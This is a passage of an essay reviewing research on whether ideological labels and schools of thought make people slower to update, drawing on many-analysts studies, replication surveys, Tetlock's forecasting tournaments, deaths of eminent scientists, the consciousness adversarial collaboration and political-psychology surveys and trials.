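The unadjusted figures show only a small difference. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The difference becomes large only after Borjas and Breznau adjust for the teams' disciplines. They defend this adjustment by arguing that sociologists, economists and political scientists learn different methods and may also differ in their politics.

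Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers and showed how much they depended on the way Borjas and Breznau had sorted teams into disciplines. The adjustment for discipline compares each team only with others in the same category, so four teams that were alone in their categories had no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. Those four teams had supplied 80 data points, which contradicted the hypothesis.

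Auspurg and Brüderl called this a coding error. When they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. The effect was also indistinguishable from zero when they measured and weighted the results as the project's earlier paper had done. According to a blog post on the dispute, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they estimated 84 versions of the analysis in all. The effect was statistically significant only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

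Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions of the analysis themselves and found the effect in 88% of them, though they used a looser significance threshold than usual. Counting versions can't settle the disagreement, because each side chose which ones to count.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error was false and that nothing in the critique warranted a correction. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) in turn accused their critics of bias. The critics had published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile. This is a weak defense. People tend to check studies they already doubt, so a run of failures is not very surprising. Whatever the critics' motives, anyone can also check the result with the four teams included.

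*The new rule in economics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, made a different complaint, about the stars that researchers put beside their stronger results. Researchers usually star a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Borjas and Breznau used a threshold of 10% in their paper and 20% in a table in their reply. The figure for their main comparison of pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.8%, well below both thresholds, but that comparison left out the four teams.

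It's also unclear which result each side would have wanted. A reader who commented on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* pointed out that some libertarians favor immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare programs. A libertarian team could therefore count as pro-immigration and still hope to find that immigration reduces that support.

Neither side has conceded. Whether or not the sorting was an error, the result depends on how four of the 71 teams are treated, which makes it too fragile to support the claim that researchers' politics shaped their findings. The critique doesn't show that politics had no effect. With only nine anti-immigration teams, a substantial bias could easily have gone undetected. Borjas and Breznau called their analysis exploratory and said the effect could be anything from small to large.

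### Psychologists and replications

The immigration project can't show whether researchers change their minds when evidence goes against them. A similar project, described in *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, did record what teams believed before and after their analysis. Beforehand, 74% thought it likely that religious people report higher well-being, and afterward 95% did. But the shift was toward what most teams already believed, which is easier than a shift away from it.

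McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, gave psychologists summaries of up to three published studies that other researchers were about to repeat on a large scale. The psychologists estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivially small. Between a year and eighteen months later, they read the results of the replications and gave new estimates, which allowed the study to measure both increases and decreases in belief. The analysis covered 1,096 people.

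McDiarmid then used Bayes' rule to calculate how much each person's belief should have changed, given how confident they were at the start and how precise the new evidence was.

| What the replication called for | Average belief before | Average belief after | Average belief according to Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confidence in the effect | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| More confidence in the effect | 68% | 80% | 97% |

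The psychologists changed their beliefs considerably in the right direction, but by less than the evidence warranted. If one treats the averages as a single person's beliefs, the disappointing replications had a likelihood ratio of about 1/30, but the psychologists updated as if it were about 1/4. The encouraging replications had a ratio of about 18, but the psychologists updated as if it were about 2.

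The psychologists made about 60% of the change in belief that the evidence required when it counted against a finding, but only about 40% when it supported one. They seem to have been slow to respond to evidence of any kind. Loyalty to published findings can't explain this, because people protecting those findings would have fully accepted the favorable results.

McDiarmid also tested for motivated reasoning by asking people to rate, on a five-point scale, how strongly they wanted each finding to hold up. When a replication went badly, those who had wanted the finding to succeed lowered their confidence more than others did, largely because they had started with more. Among people who started equally confident, those who wanted the finding to hold up more ended up slightly more confident, by about 2 percentage points for each step on the scale. Critics of labels would predict a difference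 in this direction, but it is small compared with the average drop of 35 points. In a commentary on the research, *Can scientists change their minds?*, Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021) concluded that personal investment did not undermine updating.

Some participants also predicted how they would respond to various possible results. If they reasoned fairly about hypothetical evidence but protected their beliefs from real evidence, they should have changed their beliefs less than they predicted. Instead, they changed them slightly more than predicted when the results were unfavorable, and considerably more when the results were favorable. There was also little sign that participants who had believed in an effect became more critical of a replication's methods after seeing it fail.

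The shortfall may be smaller than it looks, because McDiarmid's calculation assumes that a replication tests exactly the same effect as the original study. A psychologist who doubts this should lose less confidence in the original finding. To allow for this, he separately examined cases where participants gave the replication the best possible ratings for quality and similarity to the original. Their confidence still fell only to 17%, when it should have fallen to 4%, though some may have had other doubts that he didn't ask about. The shortfall could also be larger than it looks, because psychologists are good at guessing what a study is about, and some may have lowered their confidence more than usual to look open-minded.

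Some slowness to change one's mind may come from difficulty in reading statistics. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (2023), Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues showed psychology researchers sets of four experiments testing the same theory. The researchers believed the theory more when more of the experiments had significant results, and less when they suspected that someone had tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. But they did not give more weight to replications with plans published in advance, even though publishing plans makes such selective reporting harder. Loyalty to a school would not explain that oversight, since the experiments tested no particular school's theory.

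McDiarmid's findings are encouraging about how researchers treat results in their own discipline, but most participants probably had little at stake. One finding he used was that Americans, unlike people in Hong Kong, expect a rich person to live further north in a city than a poor one. Few psychologists would take a failed replication of this as a criticism of themselves. A psychologist whose whole school depended on a finding might respond differently. Researchers who study the long-run records of scientific fields have looked at cases closer to that.

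The psychologists also didn't have to tell their colleagues that they had changed their minds. The economist David Card, by contrast, published research concluding that a higher minimum wage would have only a minor effect on employment. In a 2006 interview that Javdani and Chang quote, he said he had lost many friends over the work, who thought he and his co-author were "traitors to the cause of economics as a whole." He gave this as one reason he stayed away from the subject afterward. A researcher who expects such a reaction may weigh the evidence on minimum wages fairly and still decide to study something else.

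## Track records: forecasters, scientific fields and tests between rival theories

McDiarmid followed the psychologists in his study for eighteen months at most. Critics of labels worry more about people who have spent decades in a school of thought and have books, students and friendships that depend on it. Nobody can run a twenty-year experiment on such people, but they leave track records, such as forecasts that did or didn't come true.

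A track record can show how people behave when being wrong has serious consequences, but it rarely shows why. If a Keynesian forecasts unemployment badly for twenty years, her label may have kept her from learning from her mistakes, or Keynesian economics may be wrong about unemployment. In the second case, someone who held the same beliefs without the label would have done equally badly.

### Scoring the experts

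In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock listened to political advisers discuss the Soviet Union. According to a summary of his 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, liberals were sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union later collapsed, advisers on both sides found strange ways to explain away their wrong predictions.

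Tetlock asked experts to put probabilities on future events, which made their mistakes harder to explain away. He reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He told Jonah Lehrer in an interview that the first round of studies covered almost 30,000 predictions from almost 300 experts.

He scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she says they will, so that about seventy of every hundred events she calls 70% likely come true. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Both measures contribute to the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between her probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't):

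Brier score = b(1 − b) + calibration error − discrimination

Here *b* is the share of all the forecast events that happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each probability she gave and how often events happened when she gave it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and *b*.

Suppose three forecasters estimate the chances of the same 100 events, and 30 of the events happen. One forecaster says 30% every time. The other two pick out the same 40 events as likely. Of those 40 events, 22 happen, as do 8 of the other 60.

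| Forecaster | Probabilities she gives | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Bold | 90% for forty events, 10% for sixty | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.218 |
| Moderate | 60% for forty events, 10% for sixty | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.170 |

The bold forecaster knows as much as the moderate one, but she is so overconfident that she scores worse than someone who knows only how often such events happen.

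Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small things. He took the metaphor from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin and classified the experts partly by questionnaire. According to the economist John Kay, people counted as hedgehogs if they agreed that indecisive people are annoying to listen to, or that the most common mistake in making decisions is to give up good ideas too soon. Foxes said they could usually see how both sides in a conflict might be right, and that they preferred to spend time with people who disagreed with them.

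Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell which events would happen. The discrimination result matters because foxes could have improved their calibration just by being cautious. Neither years of experience nor forecasting within one's own specialty made a difference to accuracy.

The foxes forecast better than other experts, but not as well as simple formulas. Collins notes that formulas that projected the recent past forward beat the experts, and that more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin.

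Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says that experts who dislike ambiguity and contradiction do even worse if they know more, because they use their knowledge selectively to justify extreme predictions. Kahan made a similar claim, that numerate partisans are more biased, but it did not hold up in larger experiments. Tetlock's claim may still be true, because his experts were forecasting real events in subjects some of them had studied for decades, while Kahan's participants were reading a table. Tetlock didn't assign knowledge at random, though, so some hedgehogs may have learned more about a subject because they already had extreme views on it.

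Explaining away a failed prediction is sometimes partly justified. Suppose an expert in 1985 is 75% sure of a theory. He thinks the Soviet Union has a 10% chance of collapsing within ten years if the theory is true and a 30% chance if it is false. When the Soviet Union collapses, he can fairly say that his theory never ruled it out. But the collapse was three times as likely if the theory was false, so his confidence in the theory should fall from 75% to 50%.

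Tetlock asked some experts for estimates like these in advance and later asked how far they had changed their minds. He reported in his book that foxes' revisions came closer than hedgehogs' to what Bayes' rule required. This comparison is more relevant to the case against labels than the accuracy scores, because it measures updating directly.

### Small changes of mind

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later led a team in a series of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on world events and could revise them until each question closed. Mellers and her colleagues found that people who revised their forecasts more often tended to be considerably more accurate. People who agreed that you should consider evidence against your beliefs were also more accurate, but by a smaller margin.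 Pavel Atanasov and his colleagues later found that the best forecasters tended to make small, frequent revisions.

Bayes' rule requires small changes in belief when each piece of evidence is weak. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a government will fall, and then reads six independent reports, each 1.25 times as likely to appear if the government is going to fall as if it isn't. Each report should raise her estimate by only five or six percentage points, but together they should raise it to 72%. If she dismisses each one as too weak to matter, she will still be at 40%. A member of a school of thought can dismiss unwelcome findings one at a time in the same way, and each dismissal will look reasonable.

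People who revise often probably also follow the news more closely and care more about winning, so frequent revision may not be what made these forecasters accurate. The questions also usually closed within months, and few volunteers had built a career on the answers. Forecasters who can adjust an estimate about next month's election may find it much harder to change their view of Marxism.

### Is a hedgehog someone with a label?

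Tetlock's questionnaire measured temperament and habits of thought, not whether people belonged to a school of thought. A libertarian who enjoys arguing with socialists and uses several theories to predict inflation could easily count as a fox. Someone who explains every war by the price of oil would be a hedgehog, even if the theory were their own invention and had no name.

Being a hedgehog overlaps with belonging to a school of thought. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes hedgehogs as people who focus on a single, coherent theoretical framework, and many schools supply one. But people who hate ambiguity may join schools for the certainty, and they might forecast just as badly without the label.

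Tetlock told Lehrer that he had tested many possible explanations of accuracy, including ideology, a doctorate and past access to classified information, and that many failed. The most consistent predictor was style of reasoning. This is some evidence against Caplan's view that a label's effect depends mainly on its content, at least for labels that political experts commonly accept. It suggests that a Keynesian who wants to forecast well should care more about using ideas from other schools than about whether to call herself a Keynesian.

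Hedgehogs may still help their fields by persisting with neglected theories, as in Kitcher's and Zollman's models, but that doesn't help someone who needs an accurate forecast.

### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences.

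Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 eminent scientists, chosen for achievements such as large grants, many citations or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper these 452 had published as head of a laboratory in their last five years of life, the team used the PubMed database to find other papers on closely related subjects, and treated each of the resulting 3,076 clusters as a small subfield.

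To estimate what would have happened without the deaths, they matched each paper with others from the same journal and year by eminent scientists who were still alive. The matched papers had similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two scientists' ages differed by no more than five years. The biologist Ira Herskowitz, for instance, died in 2003. The researchers matched his 1998 paper on yeast in *Science* with ten others, including one on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, and then compared the subfields around them. If output fell by 10% after the death in Herskowitz's subfield but by 15% in the matched ones, they would count his death as raising output by about 6%.

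After a star died, papers in the subfield by the star's coauthors fell by 20.7% compared with the matched subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. That rise kept growing and within five years had fully offset the coauthors' decline. The increase was largest for important work, reaching 38% for papers among the most cited 1%.

The new papers came mostly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from other areas, and they were less likely to build on the star's work.

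Few of the stars were in a position to keep outsiders away by blocking their grants and papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues suggest instead that outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so prominent. To look for other barriers, they compared subfields above and below the median on several measures.

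| What they compared | Change in outsiders' papers, below the median | Change in outsiders' papers, above the median |
|---|---|---|
| How often others had cited the star | +4% | +13% |
| How closely the subfield's papers resembled one another | +22% | +7% |
| How many of the star's collaborators sat on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |

Outsiders moved in most where the star had been most eminent. Among those subfields, outsiders moved in less where everyone worked on much the same thing or where the star's collaborators influenced funding. So a tight group may keep outsiders away even after its leader dies. But these are only correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance.

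These results show that outsiders stayed away, but not that anyone inside had a closed mind. The star might have welcomed a good argument that no outsider ever made. A young biologist who expects to lose a public dispute with the most cited person in a subfield has good reason to work on something else, even if that person is fair-minded. David Card stayed away from research on the minimum wage partly because of how his colleagues had reacted.

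Other evidence in the paper counts against Planck's explanation. Azoulay and colleagues note that studies have found little support for the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than beginners do. In the paper's own data, most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. If stubborn aging scientists were holding back their fields, one would expect the oldest stars' deaths to make the most difference, though some of those stars may already have lost their influence.

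The collaborators also published a fifth less in the subfield, whereas disciples determined to keep a doctrine alive would probably have kept publishing. They may have published less because they had lost a laboratory, a source of money or a colleague whose skills they needed. Most of these subfields were too small to have a name that anyone could adopt as a label.

It's also unclear whether science as a whole lost much while the stars were alive. The outsiders' total output didn't rise, so they were moving effort from other subjects. Their papers mostly added to earlier work in the subfield without overturning it, and the stars had probably contributed far more to their fields than they had held back. The clearest loss was that some productive ideas from outside arrived later than they could have.

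### Two theories of consciousness

Researchers who study consciousness belong to named, rival camps. A 2021 survey counted 29 theories of how the brain produces conscious experience, according to Zimmer (2025) in the New York Times. Supporters mostly tested each theory separately. Mudrik (2025) cites a study which found that an experiment's methods alone were enough to predict which theory it would support. To the extent that this is true, such experiments are not evidence for a theory, because they would have supported it whether or not it was true.

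Adversarial collaboration is meant to solve this problem. Supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and record what each theory predicts before anyone collects data. Psychologists have also used the method to study whether ideology makes people rigid.

In 2018 researchers met in Seattle to plan such a test of two leading theories of consciousness. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it to many other areas. Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect one another as a unified whole. Its supporters expect to find such a whole mainly toward the back of the brain.

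*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out predictions that both sides had endorsed. Suppose a volunteer looks at a picture of a face for a second. According to workspace theory, the front of her brain should become active briefly when the face appears and again when it disappears, because her brain needs to update its representation of the world at those moments. According to integrated information theory, the relevant areas at the back should stay active and synchronized for as long as she sees the face.

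Laboratories that favored neither theory ran the experiment on 256 people, using three methods of recording brain activity, including electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients. The results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025.

| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Brief activity at the front when a picture appears | Found, according to the theory's defenders |
| Workspace | The front carries information about what the person sees | Partly found, but key features were missing |
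| Workspace | Another burst at the front when the picture disappears | Not found |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay in step while the person sees the picture | Not found |

Poor equipment is unlikely to explain the missing burst. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an October 2026 article, points out that the same sites at the front of the brain responded strongly when pictures appeared, and that other parts of the brain responded when the pictures disappeared. According to idw's *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), the missing synchronization counted against integrated information theory's key prediction.

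### What the two camps did next

Neither camp gave up its theory. Workspace theorists replied in *GNW theoretical framework*, which stressed the theory's successful predictions, such as brief activity after a picture appears, regardless of how long the picture stays on the screen.

In September 2023, after the results had appeared online, 124 experts signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of the organizers was Hakwan Lau, who had developed a rival theory and reviewed the study for *Nature*. Calling a theory pseudoscience encourages people to reject it without examining it, but the signers also gave reasons. They objected that the theory implies that even plants might be slightly conscious, and that the experiment hadn't tested its fundamental claims. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact," as Zimmer reports.

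Christof Koch, a prominent supporter of the theory, did publicly concede a bet in 2023. He had bet the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998 that researchers would find out within 25 years how the brain produces consciousness. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* links his concession to the results of the collaboration. But the bet was about the progress of the whole field, so he could concede it without giving up any part of the theory.

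There isn't enough evidence here to call either camp closed-minded. Melloni and colleagues described the location of consciousness at the back of the brain as an "auxiliary" prediction of integrated information theory, one that depends on further assumptions about brain anatomy. Suppose a supporter was 90% sure of the theory, and thought the experiment had a 70% chance of finding the synchronization if the theory was true and a 30% chance if it was false. When the experiment didn't find it, the likelihood ratio was 3/7, so her odds should have fallen from 9 to 1 to about 4 to 1. She should still have been about 79% sure of the theory, so she had no reason to change sides.

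Successful predictions also count for less if rival theories make them too. Joel Snyder, a psychologist who stood by the critics' objections, told Zimmer that other theories could have made the same predictions. So the activity that workspace theorists predicted correctly should not have made them much more confident.

A supporter whose confidence fell from 90% to 79%, as the evidence warranted, would still defend her theory in public, and so would one whose confidence hadn't changed. To tell them apart, the organizers would have needed to ask each supporter how confident she was before and after the results, and how likely she thought each result would be if her theory were false. McDiarmid asked psychologists similar questions, but asking the leaders of rival schools would be a much better test of whether belonging to a school makes people slower to change their minds.

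Lau told Zimmer he didn't get the impression that the failed predictions had "done anything to the theories." The neuroscientist Anil Seth was more positive about the study, but thought the most one could hope for was that "other people may change their minds." Unlike Cicero's beginner, who had heard only one teacher, a student choosing between the theories can now see which predictions failed, and has less reason to suspect that a rival rigged the test.

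Both camps are still willing to have their theories tested. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* reports that the group had preregistered a second experiment by the time *Nature* published the first. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for tests in monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include Tononi, Koch and Lionel Naccache, who helped Dehaene develop workspace theory.

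## Refusing a label or loosening its hold: surveys and trials

People will always associate Giulio Tononi with integrated information theory, because he developed it. Most people with a label have more choice. A Keynesian can stop calling herself one, or keep the name and try to care less about it. Either step would improve her judgment only if the name, or her attachment to it, was distorting her judgment.

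Researchers can test whether labels make people less curious and slower to change their minds by comparing people who hold similar beliefs but differ in their labels or in how attached they are to them. Such people are common in American politics because many Americans' labels don't match their opinions.

### Conservatives with liberal opinions

Ellis and Stimson (2012), in *Conflicted Conservatism*, report that roughly one in three Americans who call themselves conservative hold liberal views on both economic and cultural matters. They nearly always outnumber those who hold conservative views on both. Claassen, Tucker and Smith (2015), in *Ideological Labels in America*, looked at 14 issues and also found many people with this mismatch.

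Almost nobody has the opposite mismatch, calling themselves liberal while holding conservative views. Ellis and Stimson conclude people aren't simply ignorant of what the words mean, since ignorance should produce mistakes in both directions. But "conservative" may be easier to misapply, because in everyday English it also means cautious or traditional. Ellis and Stimson themselves think some people who live traditional lives call their politics conservative for that reason.

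A person's label still gives some indication of their views. In *Ideologues without Issues*, Mason (2018) scored answers on six issues in a large national survey from 2016, from 0 for the most left-leaning to 1 for the most right-leaning. Self-described liberals averaged 0.20 and self-described conservatives 0.37. Even the conservative average was left of the midpoint, though a different set of issues might have moved both averages.

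### Whom people would marry

Lilliana Mason, a political scientist, wanted to know whether liberals and conservatives dislike each other because of their opinions or their labels. In another survey, she asked 2,500 Americans four questions to measure their attachment to the label, including how important being a liberal or a conservative was to them and how often they said "we" instead of "they" when talking about the group.

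She measured people's opinions by how consistently they fell on one side across six issues, including immigration, abortion and gun control:

consistency = |share of left-leaning answers − share of right-leaning answers|

Someone with five left-leaning answers and one right-leaning answer scores 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67, while someone with three of each scores 0. Attachment and consistency correlated at only 0.34, so many people were strongly attached to a label without holding the opinions that usually go with it.

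Mason then asked how willing people were to marry, befriend, spend time with or live next door to someone from each side. The table shows, in percentage points, how much stronger the preference for one's own side was among people with the highest score on each measure than among those with the lowest. The last row comes from the national survey, which asked how warmly people felt toward each side. Mason adjusted all the figures for factors such as party loyalty, age and income.

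| Preference for one's own side | Weakest to strongest attachment to the label | Least to most consistent opinions |
|---|---|---|
| As a spouse | 30 | 12 |
| As friends | 16 | 6 |
| As occasional company | 11 | 4 |
| As neighbors | 13 | 2 |
| Warmth of feeling | 28 | 5 |

Attachment to a label predicted hostility even in people whose opinions didn't fit it. Among conservatives with unusually left-leaning opinions, those most attached to the label kept about 15 points more distance from liberals than those least attached. The difference was the same among conservatives with right-leaning opinions.

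But the comparison may understate how much opinions matter. A woman who thinks abortion is murder and has mixed views on everything else could have a consistency score of 0, yet she might refuse to marry a liberal purely because of what he thinks about abortion. Mason checked the issues one at a time, and none predicted hostility as well as attachment did. But if people care most about different issues, no single issue will look important across the whole sample. The survey also can't show whether attachment or hostility came first, since a man who can't stand liberals may embrace the word "conservative" for that reason.

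Other political scientists disagree about the similar question of why Democrats and Republicans dislike each other. *The Nature of Affective Polarization* (2021) concludes that party identity is the main reason, and that policies associated with a party matter because they signal loyalty to it. *Is Affective Polarization Driven by Identity, Loyalty, or Substance?* (Orr, Fowler and Huber, 2023) concludes that partisans care about agreement on policy, and finds little convincing evidence that they care about identity in itself. The effects of party and policy views are hard to separate because people can guess one from the other. Someone who learns that her neighbor is a Republican can guess his view on gun control, and vice versa.

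Even if Mason is right, disliking people is different from misjudging evidence. A libertarian who would never marry a Marxist might still read his paper on rent control fairly, though she would be less likely to hear about it in conversation.

### Forty-four ways to measure rigidity

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question, because it measured how far people changed their minds. It brought together psychologists who had published conflicting answers about how political ideology relates to rigidity. Some thought conservatives were more rigid than liberals, others that the two sides were equally rigid, and others that people at both extremes were more rigid than moderates. The team included Philip Tetlock, who had scored the political experts' forecasts.

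The team listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity and rejected any that a member thought was flawed or politically slanted. The only one they all accepted was how much people change a belief after reading evidence.

They used it in two studies with a total of 6,181 Americans. Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting each one, and rated them again. The statements included some that favored the left, such as the claim that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and some that favored the right, such as the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. The team had checked beforehand that liberals and conservatives trusted the sources about equally.

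Most people moved toward the evidence, though between 11% and 25% moved away from it, depending on the statement. Conservatives moved 17.7 points in the first study and 12.8 in the second, slightly less than liberals, who moved 20.4 and 14.7. Bowes and colleagues also asked people to place themselves on a scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative and, separately, to say how they felt about topics such as abortion and patriotism. The table shows how many points further or less far people moved for each standard deviation higher they scored on a measure.

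| Measure | Difference in movement |
|---|---|
| Calling oneself more conservative in general | −0.95 |
| Calling oneself more conservative on social issues | −1.04 |
| Calling oneself more conservative on economic issues | −0.63 |
| More conservative feelings about social topics | +0.15 (could be chance) |
| More conservative feelings about economic topics | −0.13 (could be chance) |
| Placing oneself further from the middle in general | −1.53 |

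This pattern gives critics of labels only weak support. What people called themselves predicted how much they moved, while their feelings about particular topics did not, but the differences are tiny. If a typical person moved 16 points, someone one standard deviation further from the middle would have moved about 14.5. Where people place themselves on a scale is also a poor measure of how attached they are to the word at the end of it.

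Even the link with extreme views may not show bias, because people far from the political middle probably start out surer that such statements are true or false. Evidence that doubles the odds a fair reader gives a statement raises her confidence in it by 17 percentage points if she starts at 50%, but by only 5 if she starts at 90% and 8 if she starts at 10%.

The rivals agreed on the size and direction of the effects but not on how to describe them. Bowes and colleagues expected supporters of each of the first two views to read the results as evidence for their side. One camp could point out that conservatives moved less in both studies, and the other that the difference was close to zero. The team concluded that researchers "(including us)" may need to change their beliefs, and should study when ideology makes people rigid instead of whom it makes rigid.

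### Calling oneself independent

Graham advised having no political label. Many Americans seem to follow this advice by calling themselves independents. In *Motivated Independence?*, Hawkins and Nosek (2012) tested whether such people are free of party loyalty.

Researchers gave self-described independents an Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Someone who sorts faster when items about herself and items about Democrats share a key is scored as leaning toward the Democrats. The independents' scores varied considerably. The participants then read a newspaper article about two competing welfare plans, and the researchers varied which party had proposed which plan.

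The independents who leaned Democratic on the test preferred the more generous, liberal plan, and those who leaned Republican preferred the conservative one. They also favored the plan from "their" party, whatever its details. A second study, about special education, used the same method. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Will the Real Independents Please Stand Up?*, the researchers also asked independents directly whether they leaned toward a party, so the test was meant to pick up loyalties people might not know they had.

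People who refuse a label may therefore still let party affect how they judge a policy. Hawkins and Nosek suggest that some people call themselves independent to appear objective, which fits Caplan's charge that avoiding labels can become a label too.

The results are also somewhat encouraging for people who refuse labels. Party influenced independents' preferences between the plans more in a quick association test than in what they said they preferred. Hawkins and Nosek think independents may consciously override some of their partisanship. However, two association tests may agree partly because they work the same way. To show that refusing the label helps, researchers would also need to compare independents with people who lean just as far toward a party and say so.

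### Holding a label lightly

Other advice lets people keep their labels. In her 2021 book *The Scout Mindset*, Julia Galef, who writes about reasoning, recommends that people hold their identities lightly. She advises them to treat a label as a description, drop it when it stops fitting, and take pride in changing their minds. Ruth could follow this advice and still call herself a vegetarian and attend her monthly dinners, as long as she thought of the label much as Hanna thinks of not eating meat.

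Galef suggests using Caplan's test to check how lightly one holds a label. The test is to explain an opponent's view so well that other people would take you for a believer. Someone who fails probably hasn't listened to the other side. But passing shows only that someone understands the view, and Emerson's "retained attorney" could pass easily and still never change his mind.

People who take pride in changing their minds can also go too far. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a claim and meets evidence that should halve her odds, bringing her to 67%. If she enjoys being the sort of person who changes her mind, she may quarter her odds instead and drop to 50%. Her odds would then be off by a factor of two, as a loyal member's would be if she ignored the evidence and stayed at 80%. Still, most people probably need a push toward changing their minds.

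A related suggestion is to identify with a question instead of an answer. In a 2014 essay, *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, Helen Toner applied this to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. She argued that the movement consists of asking how to do the most good, and that its members' favored causes are only their current best guesses. Graham exempted "scientist" from his warning for a similar reason.

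James Fodor replied in 2019 that effective altruism is also an ideology. He argued that its members share assumptions about which problems deserve attention, which methods to use and what kinds of answers to take seriously. Ryle had said something similar about schools that share only a method, since people can dispute whether the method is good.

A movement can be both a question and a doctrine. How members treat someone whose answer changes can help show which description fits better. If a member concludes, after careful study, that funding opera houses is the best way to do good, and the others still treat her as one of them, the movement is mostly a question. If they decide she is no longer an effective altruist, it also has a doctrine, and telling members that they have only a question could make that doctrine harder for them to notice.

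Some of Graham's readers worry about his advice itself, because someone who wants to belong to a group and tells herself that she mustn't will usually still want to. She may hide the wish even from herself, as people do when they suppress an emotion. They see a small identity as a good sign, but think people should let it result from other habits rather than aim for it. Hawkins and Nosek's findings are at least consistent with this view, since some people in their study leaned toward a party despite calling themselves independent.

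All this advice rests on argument and personal experience. In a forum discussion called *Keep Your Identity Fluid*, for example, one person says they made a habit of watching for emotional attachments to groups, and that the attachments then loosened. Another prefers this to refusing to join anything, because they enjoy belonging. But people who try to loosen an attachment will want to believe they have succeeded, and feeling less attached to a group doesn't prove that they read evidence about it more fairly.

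A trial wouldn't be difficult. A researcher could ask a random half of two thousand vegetarians to spend three months saying "I don't eat meat" instead of "I'm a vegetarian." Then she could give everyone the article about broken bones and see which group took it more seriously.

### Writing about one's sense of humor

Psychologists have run trials of self-affirmation, in which people think about something they value in themselves before they read unwelcome evidence. The theory is that people defend a belief when giving it up would lower their self-worth, so remembering that they are funny or a good friend should make it easier to concede an argument about politics.

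Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, tried this on 72 students who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty. Some wrote about times when a quality they valued, such as their sense of humor, had made them feel good about themselves. The others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. All then read a made-up four-page scientific report attacking their view. Supporters, for instance, read that murder rates had risen in 12 of 14 states after those states adopted the death penalty.

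The report persuaded the students who had written about themselves more than it persuaded the others. In another of the team's experiments, about abortion, people who had affirmed themselves were more critical of the debater on their own side and less confident in their own opinion. This makes it less likely that self-affirmation just makes people easier to persuade of anything.

Eight research teams later tried to use self-affirmation to reduce partisan bias. They pooled eleven experiments, including unpublished ones, on outcomes such as belief in conspiracy theories, political facts and dislike of the other party. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pooled estimate of the effect was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.01. Self-affirmation also made no difference when people had a political identity to protect, which is where it should have helped most.

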